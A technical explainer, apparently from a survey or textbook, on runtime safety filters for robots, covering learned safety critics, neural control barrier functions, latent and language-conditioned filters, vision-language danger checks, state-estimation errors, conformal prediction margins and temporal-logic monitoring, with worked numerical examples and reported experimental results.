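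Chen and Nan (2026), in *Closed-loop Real-time Safety Critic as Guardrail in Robotics*, trained a critic with two outputs, one for collisions and one that gives an earlier warning. The warning label depends on how close the robot is to an obstacle, whether it is heading towards it, and how much of the near future it will spend too close. The last part is

r = (Σ λᵏ e_{t+k}) / (Σ λᵏ), for k = 0 to H − 1,

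where e is 1 at every step within a warning distance and λ gives later steps less weight. With λ = 0.8 and H = 5, a robot that is too close only in the last two steps scores 0.27, and one that is too close only in the first two scores 0.54.

A competent policy rarely gets into danger, so recordings of it contain few dangerous situations. Chen and Nan therefore also recorded random movements and policies designed to drive into obstacles. When the robot is in use, the tester allows low-risk actions. If an action is moderately risky, the tester searches similar actions for a safer alternative. If a collision is likely, a separately trained recovery controller takes over.

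| Simulated task | Runs with a collision, no critic | Runs with a collision, critic |
|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | 58.7% | 29.0% |
| Large maze | 65.3% | 41.3% |
| Arm reaching past an obstacle | 70% | 0% |
| Arm lifting an object over a wall | 94% | 13% |

The robot in the last task also succeeded more often, in 95.3% of runs instead of 90.0%. But all the tests were in simulation, where the critic received exact distances. The labels also came from a distance formula, so these results are about collisions, which engineers can already write down. For spilling or tearing, someone would first have to supply the labels.

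### Turning a controller into a barrier function

Unlike a critic's score, a control barrier function comes with a proof, and a neural network can represent such a function for a robot too complicated to analyse by hand. The obvious way to train the network is to penalise it wherever it breaks the barrier condition. *How to Train Your Neural Control Barrier Function* (So, Serlin and colleagues, 2023) points out that the network can then get a perfect training score by classifying no state as safe. Developers usually prevent this by giving the network a set of states that it must classify as safe, but they don't know the right set in advance. If the set is too large, no valid barrier function exists, and if it is too small, the filter is needlessly cautious.

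So and colleagues avoid the problem with a recipe like the one in the section on barrier functions, but any controller π can take the place of the evasive manoeuvre, even a poor one. They let π run from a state x and record the smallest safety margin l that ever occurs:

V^π(x) = min l(x_t) over all t ≥ 0.

(Their paper uses the opposite sign.) They prove that this function is a barrier function for every π. While π is running, the smallest margin still to come cannot fall below the current value of V^π. The command from π therefore always satisfies the barrier condition, so a permitted command exists even when the motors are weak.

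For the warehouse robot, full braking again gives V = d − v²/(2a). Braking at only 0.8 m/s² also gives a valid but more cautious barrier function. When the robot is 0.8 m from an obstacle and moving at 1.2 m/s, the value of this function is 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1 m, although the robot could stop with 0.35 m to spare by braking fully.

To enlarge the safe set, So and colleagues attach the filter to the controller, treat the combination as a new controller and train again. They tested this on two simulated drones that had to stay within radio range of each other and avoid a moving obstacle. Two rounds of retraining brought the share of unsafe starting states close to zero, 90% lower than with the next best method. The approach also worked on a simulated F-16 when the proposer commanded a dive into the ground. That simulation has 16 state variables, far too many for a grid calculation.

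### What the theorem covers

The theorem applies to the exact function V^π, but the robot uses a network that approximates it. At 0.40 m from the obstacle and 1.2 m/s, the exact value for full braking is −0.05 m. If the network's output is 0.1 m too high there, the tester will treat the robot as safe when it can no longer stop in time. A network with small errors in its values can also have larger errors in its slopes, which the barrier condition depends on.

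So and colleagues state that they cannot claim any safety guarantee without verifying that the network satisfies the barrier condition, which they did not do in their experiments. The method also assumes an accurate model of how the robot moves.

*Value Functions as Control Barrier Functions* (Tan, McCarthy and colleagues, 2023) proves a theorem that allows for errors in the network. The robot earns a reward of 1 for every step until a violation ends the run, and each reward counts slightly less than the one before, by a factor γ. A state from which the robot can stay safe forever is worth 1/(1 − γ), while a state from which it must fail within k steps is worth at most (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, the safe state is worth 100 and a state at most ten steps from failure is worth at most about 9.6, so a threshold between these values separates the two.

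Suppose every doomed state leads to a violation within H steps. If the network's error is below ε in every state, and

ε < γᴴ / (2(1 − γ)),

then the network's output minus a suitable threshold is a valid barrier function. For H = 10, the error may be as large as 45 on a scale of 0 to 100. However, the tolerance shrinks quickly for slow dangers. If a pan catches fire a minute after the robot leaves the stove on, H is 1,200 at 20 steps a second, and the error must stay below 0.0003.

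Nobody can check this condition directly, because that would require the exact value function the network is meant to replace. Tan and colleagues instead tested the barrier conditions at randomly chosen states. They define *validity* as the share of states where the conditions hold, and *coverage* as the share that the network classifies as safe.

The main test was balancing a pole on a simulated cart. A plain network kept the pole up for 493 of 500 steps on average, but its validity was only 48%. Good performance on a task is therefore weak evidence that the same network can act as a safety filter. Limiting the output to the possible range and training on examples of unsafe states raised validity to about 100%. The best filter still did not prevent every violation when the proposer chose actions at random.

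Tan and colleagues describe their check as a statistical argument, not a formal proof, so Wan and colleagues go too far when they write that it supplies the verification step that So and colleagues skipped. If 10,000 random states show no violation of the barrier conditions, the true share of violating states could still be about 0.03%. A robot making 20 decisions a second passes through 72,000 states an hour, so it could meet about 20 violating states in that time, or more if it spends much of its time near the edge of the safe set, where errors matter most. The verifiers described in the stability section can rule out such violations only for small systems.

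### Learning only the correction

Engineers can also design the network so that some errors are impossible. Since the value function never exceeds the present distance to the obstacle, Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, writes it as

V = l − r, with r ≥ 0.

The robot computes the distance l directly, and the network supplies only the correction r for the robot's speed, direction and limits. The network therefore cannot classify a position inside a detected obstacle as safe, however large its error.

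The network can still classify a state as safe when a collision is unavoidable. At 0.40 m from an obstacle and 1.2 m/s, the correct value of r is 0.45 m. If the network outputs 0.30 m, V is 0.10 m and the tester passes a robot that will crash. In the worst case, r is zero and the tester checks only distance. For this reason, Derajić calls the learned functions barrier *candidates*.

Computing an exact value function for every new room would take too long, so these networks use the current sensor readings or detected obstacles to produce a function for that scene. Most of the training labels come from grid calculations. For robots with up to 13 state variables, Derajić replaces the grid with a search that tries only extreme commands, such as full braking or full steering. This works because, for the type of robot model used, one of the extreme commands is always among the best. In simulations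 and on real ground and flying robots, the learned functions prevented collisions better than geometric and hand-designed alternatives, especially with moving obstacles and short planning horizons.

### Filtering from camera images alone

A robot with only an ordinary colour camera has no measured distances to give to such a function. In *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters*, Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a *student* network to imitate a *teacher*, a barrier filter that works in a simulator and receives the exact positions of the robot, the obstacles and a walking person. The student receives three recent images, the robot's speed and the proposed command, and outputs a corrected command.

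The teacher must not react to things the student cannot detect. If it braked for a person behind a wall, the student would have to learn to brake for no visible reason. The teacher therefore considers a person only if they appear in at least one of the three images. It also adds a margin, because the person may have changed speed since they were last seen. When Yoo and colleagues removed the margin, the share of runs in which the student hit a person rose from 10.8% to 15.3%.

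Most commands need no correction, so a student could score well in training by copying every command. To prevent this, Yoo and colleagues altered the commands in each recorded scene and had the teacher correct the altered versions too. This expanded the data for each site from 1.5 million to 12 million examples. The student also had to predict whether a person was in view.

In simulation, across three navigation policies and three sites, 53.0% of runs were free of collisions without a filter, 86.1% with the student and 91.5% with the teacher. On a real robot, 71 of 90 runs were free of collisions with the student and 39 of 90 without it. The robot collided with a person in 10 runs with the student and 29 without. The people had not appeared in the training data, but the simulator contained detailed copies of the three test sites, and each student was trained for one of them.

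The student is also hard to verify. It outputs a command rather than a value of h, so engineers cannot check it against the barrier condition or tell how much margin the robot has left.

### Reachability inside a learned model

The teacher in that experiment had a formula for danger. A *latent safety filter* is meant for cases where no formula exists, such as the spilled coffee. It has four parts:

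1. An encoder compresses the camera images into a list of numbers z, called the *latent state*.
2. A world model, trained on recordings of the robot, predicts the next latent state f(z, a) after an action a.
3. A classifier, trained on labelled images, outputs a margin l(z) that is negative if the coffee has spilled.
4. A reachability calculation combines the predictions with the classifier.

The calculation uses a step-by-step version of the value function from the reachability section:

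V(z) = min{l(z), max_a V(f(z, a))}.

Suppose l is 1 before a spill and −1 after it. The robot is moving fast with a full cup and can either keep its speed or slow down. If it keeps its speed, every action at the next step spills the coffee, so the next state has a value of min{1, −1} = −1. If it slows down, it can carry on without spilling, and the next state has a value of 1. The present state is still safe because min{1, max{−1, 1}} = 1, but the tester rejects the proposal to keep the speed, even though an image of the cup at that moment would show nothing wrong.

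Latent states have too many dimensions to compute V on a grid, so developers approximate it with reinforcement learning. The result depends on both the world model and the classifier. Because the equation is based on the action with the best predicted future, one overly favourable prediction can give a safe value to a state from which failure is unavoidable.

Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, attribute latent filters to 2025 work by Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy and to their own work from the same year. They point out that each of these filters enforces one fixed rule. If a filter prevents spills and the owner wants the robot to stay away from the wine bottle instead, developers typically have to redesign or retrain it.

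### One filter for many rules

Tabbara and colleagues tried to solve this by giving the filter its rule as a sentence, such as "avoid the milk box". The image encoder of π0.5, the VLA policy from the earlier tests, combines the sentence, two camera views and the robot's joint readings into one latent state. A critic, trained on simulated runs without a world model, then scores the proposed action. If the score is too low, the filter samples alternatives, some near the proposed action and some from a policy trained for safety, and chooses the passing one closest to the proposed action.

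In two of the simulated tasks, placing a block and wiping a table, the rule specified which one or two of the three objects the arm had to avoid. In the third task, stacking coloured blocks, it specified which block to grasp next. The unfiltered controller always reached for the nearest block, which was always the wrong one at the start. Tabbara and colleagues compared a single filter for all rules with separate filters for each rule. They also compared filters given images with filters given exact positions. Each figure comes from 50 runs.

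| Filter | Placing: collisions | Wiping: collisions | Three blocks: right order | Four blocks: right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 84% | 0% | 0% |
| Exact positions, one per rule | 48% | 18% | 80% | 92% |
| Exact positions, one for all | 46% | 48% | 82% | 94% |
| Images, one per rule | 56% | 58% | 74% | 50% |
| Images, one for all | 46% | 72% | 80% | 64% |

A single filter handled the ordering rules about as well as separate filters did. It was much worse in the wiping task with exact positions, where it allowed collisions in 24 runs, compared with 9 for the separate filters. With images, it allowed collisions in 36 of the 50 wiping runs, compared with 42 without any filter, a difference that could be due to chance.

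Poor perception is only part of the explanation. In the placing task, the single filter's collision rate was 46% with either images or exact positions. The filters also made the robot much less useful. With the single image-based filter, placing success fell from 100% to 40%, and the share of dirt wiped fell from 62% to 6%.

Tabbara and colleagues tested whether the single filter followed the sentence or avoided everything by setting up scenes with two objects and naming one in the rule. In the placing task, when the controller headed for the unnamed object, the arm reached it in 74% of runs. When it headed for the named object, the arm hit it in 26%. With objects that had not appeared in training, the figures were 60% and 52%, so the filter barely distinguished between the two. In the stacking task, the filter worked better with new colours, keeping the right order in 82% of runs with three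 blocks but only 44% with four.

If this filter checked actions proposed by π0.5 itself, the check would be less independent, because the filter and π0.5 would share an image encoder. These experiments used simple programmed controllers to propose actions, so that combination remains untested.

### Dangerous in this context

The labels in these experiments again came from distances, but labeling many household dangers requires knowledge about the world. For example, turning on a microwave is dangerous if there is a fork inside but harmless if there is only soup. A *semantic check* determines whether an action is dangerous in its context, and vision-language models are the obvious candidates for this task.

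Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, tested how well such models recognise physical danger. They based their benchmark, ASIMOV-2.0, on reports of injuries from US hospitals and on typical limits of robots. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro turned these into scenarios, and other Google models generated images and videos. Human raters supplied the correct answers, and the researchers removed items on which the raters disagreed too much. The benchmark has three parts:

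- *Text.* There are 319 written scenarios, each with a proposed action. In one, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's case in his mouth. The model names the likely injury, rates its severity and judges what effect the action would have.
- *Video.* There are 287 short clips, 94 of which show a realistic injury. The model also gives the last moment at which a robot could have prevented it.
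- *Images.* There are 164 pictures, each with a rule such as a maximum load of 10 kg per arm. The model points to the objects that the robot may handle.

GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 correctly named the likely injury in an average of 92.3% of the written scenarios. The top models scored only 74% on whether an action was safe, which is the question a tester has to answer. Accuracy at recognising risks was also 27% lower in video than in text for Claude Opus 4.1, and 40% lower for GPT-5.

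Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimate of the last moment to intervene was off by 0.75 seconds on average, during which the warehouse robot travels 0.9 m. On the image questions, the models pointed to a forbidden object in 38.6% to 75% of cases, most often because they misjudged what a gripper could hold. Giving the models more computing time to reason reduced the errors, as did training them on 200 more examples. Smaller models, the ones fast enough to run on a robot, generally did worse.

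Jindal and colleagues tested models from September 2025, and models have improved a lot since. Google's models wrote the scenarios, which may have favoured Gemini. In 2026, Tabbara and colleagues ran a related test on eleven newer models. They showed each model 500 pairs of camera views and asked whether the robot had broken a rule against disturbing a particular object. The robot had done so in half of the pairs.

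| Model | Violations recognised | Safe scenes recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 56.4% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.8% | 91.2% |
| RoboBrain2.0-32B | 85.6% | 35.6% |
| Cosmos v3 Super | 0% | 100% |

Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 had the highest overall accuracy but missed nearly half of the violations. Some violations, such as an object that had moved slightly, would be hard for anyone to recognise without an earlier image for comparison. The test did not include the model's successor, Gemini Robotics ER 2. Tabbara and colleagues concluded that the models were not yet reliable enough to define danger for a filter, so they kept to distance formulas for their labels.

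### Rules that a model writes as code

A vision-language model can also write a rule for the situation, and ordinary software can then check the action against it. *RoboSafe* (2025) describes a tester that does this before each step of a household robot's plan. The model lists the visible objects with properties such as "sharp", and the tester retrieves similar cases from its memory. The model then writes a condition as a line of code, for example that the object in the robot's hand must not be a knife, fork or hammer. The tester blocks any action that breaks the condition.

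Other dangers come from the order of actions, and *RoboSafe* has three kinds of timing rule for them:

- A *prerequisite* requires an earlier action, such as taking the fork out before turning on the microwave.
- An *obligation* requires a later action within a set number of steps, such as turning off the stove.
- An *adjacency* rule requires one action to follow another immediately.

If the plan breaks a timing rule, the tester inserts the missing action and then returns to the original plan.

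The experiments used three planning programs based on GPT-4o in a simulated home, with Gemini 2.5 Flash writing the rules. The table gives averages over the three programs.

| Tester | Dangerous tasks carried out | Safe tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1% | 96.2% |
| AgentSpec (rules written by people) | 66.2% | 91.2% |
| ThinkSafe (a model judges each action) | 7.6% | 24.1% |
| *RoboSafe* | 4.8% | 89.0% |

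ThinkSafe stopped almost as many dangerous tasks as *RoboSafe*, but it also stopped most of the safe ones. AgentSpec's fixed rules allowed safe tasks but missed many dangerous ones. *RoboSafe* did well on both measures, although its memory started with eight examples from the same benchmark as the test tasks. In many of those tasks, the harm is also clear from the instruction, such as pouring water on a laptop. A harder test would be an instruction to hand over a knife when only the camera image shows that the recipient is a child.

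Timing dangers were much harder to prevent. In long tasks, the share of plans that met all the timing rules rose from 10.0% to only 36.7%. In two demonstrations, *RoboSafe* stopped a real robot arm from swinging a knife and from dropping a wooden block on a figure lying below.

Rules in code are easy to read and log, and the software applies them the same way every time. But like other rule-based checks, they depend on the description of the scene, so the microwave rule will allow the action if the model leaves out the fork. The reported time per action, which covers verification and execution, rose only from 0.13 to 0.15 seconds, but it probably leaves out the time Gemini needs to describe the scene and write the rule. *RoboSafe* is therefore better suited to checking the steps of a plan than individual motor commands.

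## When the tester's picture of the world is wrong

Even a correctly computed check can return the wrong verdict if the state estimate is wrong. Four kinds of error are common:

- *Occlusion.* An object blocks the sensors' view of whatever is behind it. If the software fills the gap from an old map, a pallet on the hidden floor never enters the calculation.
- *Delay.* The estimate describes the world as it was when the sensors took their readings. The warehouse robot needs a gap of 2.55 m from a person walking towards it at 1.6 m/s. If a camera frame shows 2.70 m but is 0.2 seconds old, the person has since come 0.32 m closer. The tester passes the action although the true gap is 2.38 m.
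- *Drift.* Small measurement errors add up as the robot moves. If its wheel sensors are off by 1%, after 30 m the robot could be 0.3 m from where the software places it. A shelf that seems to be 1.1 m away may then be only 0.8 m away.
- *Mistaken identity.* The software confuses one object with another, so the tester applies the wrong rule. If it labels a person standing still as a pillar, the tester leaves out the distance that the person could walk and requires a gap of 0.95 m instead of 2.55 m.

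### Silent failure

Or uses the term *silent failure* for a case in which the tester authorises an action that it should not have authorised, while all the software keeps running normally. In symbols, a silent failure occurs when

ρ = authorise, and M = 0 or V = 0.

Here ρ is the verdict. M is 1 if the action would also pass with the true state in place of the estimate, and V is 1 if the evidence about the state is good enough to act on. Driving across floor the robot can't observe is therefore a silent failure, even if the floor turns out to be empty.

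The definition is more useful for classifying failures than for detecting them. Computing M requires the true state, which is available in a simulator or sometimes after an accident. V depends on how much evidence the engineers require.

Or's warehouse case, with its outdated map, is an example. Suppose the map shows 3 m of free floor, but someone has left a pallet 0.8 m ahead of the robot. The failure then develops in four steps:

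1. The planner proposes a shortcut through the aisle, because the map shows that the aisle is clear.
2. The semantic check passes the instruction "move to the target pallet", which is harmless.
3. The collision check compares the required 0.95 m with the 3 m on the map. It gets c = 0.95 − 3 = −2.05 and passes the action.
4. The robot holds 1.2 m/s for another half second and covers 0.6 m.

The pallet is only 0.2 m away, but the robot travels 0.3 m before its brakes act, so it hits the pallet at full speed. No component reports a fault. According to Or, the missing step is a check on the state estimate, which should have rejected the command because the evidence that the floor was free was too weak.

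### Requiring safety in every possible state

A cautious tester doesn't rely on one estimate. It uses an *uncertainty set* U, which contains every state that the robot and its surroundings could be in, given the known errors. Or's robust check calculates the worst result over that set:

q(a) = max over all s in U, and over all k, of c_k(a, s).

The tester authorises the action only if q(a) ≤ 0, so each constraint must hold for every state in the set.

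Suppose the robot measures a clearance of 1.1 m and needs 0.95 m to stop, including its margin. The constraint is c = 0.95 − d, where d is the true clearance, so the worst case is the shortest clearance in the set.

| Possible error | True clearance | Worst value of c | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1 m | −0.15 m | Authorise |
| 0.1 m | 1.0 to 1.2 m | −0.05 m | Authorise |
| 0.2 m | 0.9 to 1.3 m | +0.05 m | Refuse |

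The measurement is the same in every row, so a tester that ignored the error would always authorise the action. With an error of 0.2 m, the tester could also modify the action, because the robot can stop within 0.9 m if it slows to 1.14 m/s.

Errors in several quantities combine. If the robot might be moving at 1.25 m/s instead of 1.2, it needs just over 1.00 m, and the action in the second row fails by about a millimetre. Engineers also have to decide which errors the 0.2 m safety margin already covers, or the tester will count them twice.

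A larger set leads to more false rejections and a smaller one to more missed violations, so its size should come from measured errors.

### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* turns a record of past errors into a margin with a known failure rate. It works with any estimator, including a neural network that nobody can analyse, and makes no assumption about the shape of the error distribution. The procedure has four steps:

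1. Collect cases in which both the estimate and the true value are known. The developers must not have used these cases to train the estimator.
2. Calculate an error score for each case. For clearance, a suitable score is the estimate minus the true value, since only overestimates are dangerous.
3. Sort the K scores from smallest to largest and choose an acceptable failure rate δ.
4. Take the score at position p as the margin, and subtract it from each new estimate.

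Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, give the position as

p = ⌈(K + 1)(1 − δ)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.

Suppose engineers compare the robot's estimates with a tape measure in 19 cases. The overestimates, in centimetres, are 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 11, 13, 16 and 24. For a new estimate of 1.10 m, the results are:

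| Acceptable failure rate | Position | Margin | Clearance after margin | Verdict (0.95 m needed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16th | 11 cm | 0.99 m | Authorise |
| 10% | 18th | 16 cm | 0.94 m | Refuse |
| 5% | 19th | 24 cm | 0.86 m | Refuse |

The method works because, if the new case resembles the old ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has an 18/20, or 90%, chance of being among the lowest 18. For a failure rate of 1%, the formula gives the 20th position, but there are only 19 scores, so the margin is infinite. The engineers need at least 99 cases to get a finite margin.

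The guarantee holds only on average over all cases. If 10% of aisles are dark, a 90% guarantee can still be met when the estimator is accurate in every bright aisle and wrong in every dark one.

Even a low failure rate per check adds up over a shift, so engineers can instead score each complete run by its largest error. The failure rate then applies to runs, but the margin is larger and each run supplies only one score.

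### What breaks the guarantee

The ranking argument requires the scores to be *exchangeable*. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines this as having a joint distribution that stays the same under any reordering of the scores. The order of the old and new cases must therefore carry no information about their errors.

Robot data often violate this condition. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) points out that successive measurements from a robot tend to be correlated, and that new data can differ from the calibration data because the environment or the operator's behaviour changes, hardware wears or sensors drift. If the 19 measurements come from a clean warehouse, they are a poor guide to errors after dust has settled on the lens.

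The tester can also cause the change. A larger margin makes the robot drive more slowly and keep further from shelves, so its sensors measure from distances that were rare in the calibration runs. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) calculates the worst change a controller update could cause and allows for it in the next margin.

*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes two other approaches. If engineers know how conditions will change, they can give more weight to the calibration cases that resemble the new conditions. Otherwise, the method can adjust the margin after errors occur. This second approach is weak for a robot near people, because the first errors may cause harm before the margin is adjusted.

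A margin can also cover any change up to a stated size. Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*, measure the change in several ways, one of which is *total variation*. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new conditions give to the same event. If the total variation is at most ε, the position becomes

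p = ⌈(K + 1)(1 − δ + ε)⌉.

In the example, with a failure rate of 20% and a change of up to 0.1, the 18th score sets the margin instead of the 16th. The margin grows from 11 to 16 cm, and the tester refuses the action. If the change ε reaches the failure rate δ, no finite margin exists, however much data the engineers collect.

Zhao and colleagues tried this on simulated altitude recordings of an F-16, with more noise in the test data than in the calibration data. Over 50 repetitions, the ordinary margin fell short of the intended 80% coverage and the larger one reached it. They had estimated the size of the change from data, which may be impossible before a robot enters a new building. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to drone swarms. The researchers acknowledge that the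 size of the change is often not known exactly, and they treat it as a setting that engineers can raise for extra caution.

A single margin that covers every condition can be needlessly large. *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates a new margin for the conditions the robot observes. In the paper's simulation, a vehicle measures how quickly two other road users move sideways. A generative model then produces artificial prediction errors typical of that behaviour. The planner uses these errors to calibrate the margin, with an added allowance for the generative model's inaccuracy.

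The tests covered ten environments, five of which the generative model had not been trained on. When the vehicle planned its route once and followed it, fixed calibration data led to frequent safety violations, and artificial data without the added allowance led to some. With the allowance, the vehicle was safe in nearly all runs and coverage met the 90% target in every environment. Each planning step took up to half a second, which is acceptable for choosing a route but far too slow for checking motor commands.

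### Rules about timing

Many safety rules cover a period of time rather than a single moment. For example, a robot may have to stay 0.5 m from a person for the next two seconds, or slow down within two seconds of entering a zone. *Signal temporal logic (STL)* is a formal language for such rules. According to *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026), Maler and Nickovic introduced it in 2004. STL extends an older logic for sequences of discrete events to continuous signals and explicit time limits.

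STL builds rules from simple conditions such as "the gap is at least 0.5 m". The operator G, for "always", requires a condition to hold throughout an interval. F, for "eventually", requires it to hold at some time in the interval. There is also an "until" operator, which requires one condition to hold until another becomes true. The rule about the person is

G_[0,2] (d ≥ 0.5).

Software can calculate a *satisfaction margin*, which measures by how much a motion satisfies or violates a rule. The margin is positive if the motion satisfies the rule and negative if it violates it, which is the opposite of the sign convention for c. For a simple condition, the margin is the distance from the limit. If the condition must "always" hold, the rule's margin is the lowest in the interval, and if it must "eventually" hold, the rule's margin is the highest. If two rules must both hold, their combined margin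 is the lower of the two.

Suppose a robot must keep a gap of at least 0.5 m for the next two seconds, and its predicted gaps at half-second intervals are 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.8 m. The smallest gap is 0.6 m, so the margin is 0.1 m. Suppose the robot must also slow to 0.3 m/s at some point in the same period, and its predicted speeds are 1.2, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1 m/s. The lowest speed is 0.1 m/s, so the margin is 0.2 m/s. Combining the two rules requires taking the lower margin, but 0.1 m and 0.2 m/s can't be compared, so engineers first have to convert both to a common scale.

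Zhao and colleagues' simulated factory task combines such rules. A robot arm must eventually show a box to a human inspector and eventually put it down at its destination. Whenever the box is within 0.9 m of the inspector, its speed must always stay at or below 0.6 m/s.

### Warning before a violation

A satisfaction margin calculated from a prediction inherits the prediction's errors. Lindemann and colleagues correct for these with conformal prediction. A neural network predicts the next few seconds from the motion so far, and software calculates the predicted margin ρ̂. In each calibration run, they compare ρ̂ with the true margin ρ and use the difference ρ̂ − ρ as the error score. The procedure above turns these scores into a bound C, and the tester raises a warning unless

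ρ̂ > C.

The tester issues a warning if the predicted gap leaves a margin of 0.10 m and C is 0.16 m, even though the prediction contains no violation. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) links a similar warning to a safety override that takes effect when the worst-case margin is negative.

Lindemann and colleagues tested the method on a simulated F-16 that had to stay above 750 m for the next two seconds. They used 5,680 calibration runs and accepted a failure rate of 5%. In 100 test runs, the aircraft never broke the rule when the method had predicted it would comply. The true margin was within the calculated bound in 96 runs, close to the intended 95.

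They also tested two simulated car controllers on a long bend, with a limit on how far the car could stray from the centre of its lane. The method wrongly cleared one of 100 runs with one controller and none with the other. These counts do not include false warnings.

The 5% is also a share of all runs, not just of those the tester clears. If the tester cleared only one run in ten, up to half of the cleared runs could break the rule without violating the guarantee.

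A second version of the method puts an error bound around each predicted state, then calculates the worst satisfaction margin within those bounds. This helps a planner find an alternative by showing which part of a rule is at risk. But the 5% has to be divided among all 200 predicted time steps, so the method needs at least 3,999 calibration runs and is more cautious. Zhao and colleagues avoid the division by using the largest scaled error in each run as the score.

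Either way, the prediction must cover at least the second that the warehouse robot needs to stop.

### Calibrated control from camera images

Engineers can apply the same approach to systems that plan with latent states, like the latent safety filters in the previous section. Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Pixels to Proofs*, use conformal prediction to calibrate three parts of such a system:

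- *The world model.* They measure its errors in predicting the next latent state and turn them into a set of possible errors for each step.
- *The safety classifier.* They run it on images known to show violations and raise its threshold until it wrongly accepts no more than the chosen share.
- *The familiar region.* They fit an ellipsoid around most of the calibration states, and the planner may use only states inside it.

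The planner surrounds its intended motion with a tube of states that the robot could reach given these errors, and requires every state in the tube to be safe and familiar. This applies the robust check from earlier in this section to latent states. Nath and colleagues prove that the true motion stays in the tube with the chosen probability if errors during use are exchangeable with those in the calibration data.

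The method was compared with simpler planners and a latent safety filter in three simulated tasks. An arm had to keep a joint within certain angles, a gripper carrying a cube had to stay below 9 cm, and two arms had to move a rope around an obstacle. The table shows the share of runs that satisfied each task's constraint.

| Method | Joint angle | Cube | Rope |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety constraint | 0% | 0% | 54% |
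| Constraint without tube or familiar region | 100% | 25% | 78% |
| Constraint with familiar region only | 100% | 31% | 69% |
| Latent safety filter | 100% | 0% | 37% |
| Full method | 100% | 94% | 100% |

The tube accounts for most of the improvement, since the familiar region alone made little difference. With about 35 runs per task, even zero violations would be compatible with a true violation rate of about 8%. Planning took 0.36 to 0.65 seconds per step. Nath and colleagues also moved a rope with two physical arms, but without the safety constraints, so the safety results come only from simulation.

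All three calibrated parts use the same image encoder. If it produces nearly the same numbers for a full cup and an empty one, neither the classifier nor the familiar region can distinguish them.

### Checking the evidence itself

Margins assume that the sensors work about as well as they did during calibration, so the tester also needs to check the evidence behind the estimate before using it.

One check compares sensors that measure the same thing. Suppose a laser scanner measures 1.1 m of free floor and a depth camera measures 0.7 m, each with a possible error of 0.1 m. The two ranges don't overlap, so at least one sensor must be wrong. Until the robot resolves the conflict, the tester can assume only 0.6 m of free floor, the low end of the camera's range. Agreement is less conclusive, because both sensors may measure through a glass door.

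The age of the data is easier to check. The tester can reject any frame older than a set limit, or enlarge the uncertainty set by the distance a person could have walked since the frame was taken. This works only if the timestamp records when the camera took the image, because a timestamp added when the computer received it misses delays in the camera or network. The map can also be out of date even when the position reading is recent.

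*Out-of-distribution detectors* flag unfamiliar scenes by comparing the current input with earlier data. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* sets its alarm threshold using only normal runs. It smooths the anomaly score over time, takes the highest value in each run, and chooses a threshold that few normal runs exceed. This limits the rate of false alarms if conditions stay the same, but it puts no limit on missed failures because the calibration data contains no failures.

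*SAFECAST* (2026) instead predicts failures from a VLA policy's internal activity, using a calibrated threshold that changes during the run. Like the attention-based filter KNOWS, it is only partly independent of the policy, because an object that doesn't change that activity can't affect the prediction.

Or points out that these detectors do not determine whether a particular action is safe. A new poster on the wall may trigger an alarm even when the aisle is clear, while a familiar scene can still be dangerous. Uncertainty estimates also don't indicate which fallback to use. In *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, a survey of robot manipulation, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) describe interventions triggered by uncertainty as immature.

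### Hazards that no sensor detected

Suppose a person stands behind a shelf at the end of the aisle. The sensor readings are consistent and recent, and the aisle looks like hundreds of others. Every check on this data passes because the person has not affected any measurement.

The tester can prepare for this by recording which areas the sensors can't observe and assuming that a person could step out of any of them at walking speed. For a blind corner 1 m ahead, the warehouse robot would have to slow to about 0.29 m/s to stop before someone walking straight towards it reached it. That is about a quarter of its normal speed, so a warehouse with many blind corners may need extra cameras or mirrors, or routes that keep people and robots apart.

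This precaution fails if the robot wrongly classifies an area as observed and empty. A laser scanner mounted at ankle height detects a table's legs but not its top, so the software may mark the space between the legs as free. The robot's arm could then hit the tabletop. Calibration won't reveal this mistake if the engineers measured clearance only at ankle height, because the errors they recorded would all be small.

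## Testing the tester

Engineers measure missed violations as a share of all unsafe actions, and false rejections as a share of all safe ones. How often each error occurs in use also depends on what share of the proposed actions are unsafe.

Suppose a robot proposes 10,000 actions a day, 10 of which are unsafe. Its tester catches 99% of the unsafe actions and wrongly refuses 1% of the safe ones. On an average day, the verdicts are:

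| Proposed actions | Passed | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| 10 unsafe | 0.1 | 9.9 |
| 9,990 safe | 9,890.1 | 99.9 |

The tester misses one unsafe action in ten days and stops the robot needlessly about 100 times a day. Only 9% of its refusals concern a real danger, so a supervisor who has to review them may soon stop looking closely. Engineers would have to lower the false-rejection rate to 0.01% to cut the needless stops to one a day. Overall accuracy is a poor guide here, because this tester is right 99% of the time, while one that passed every action would be right 99.9% of the time.

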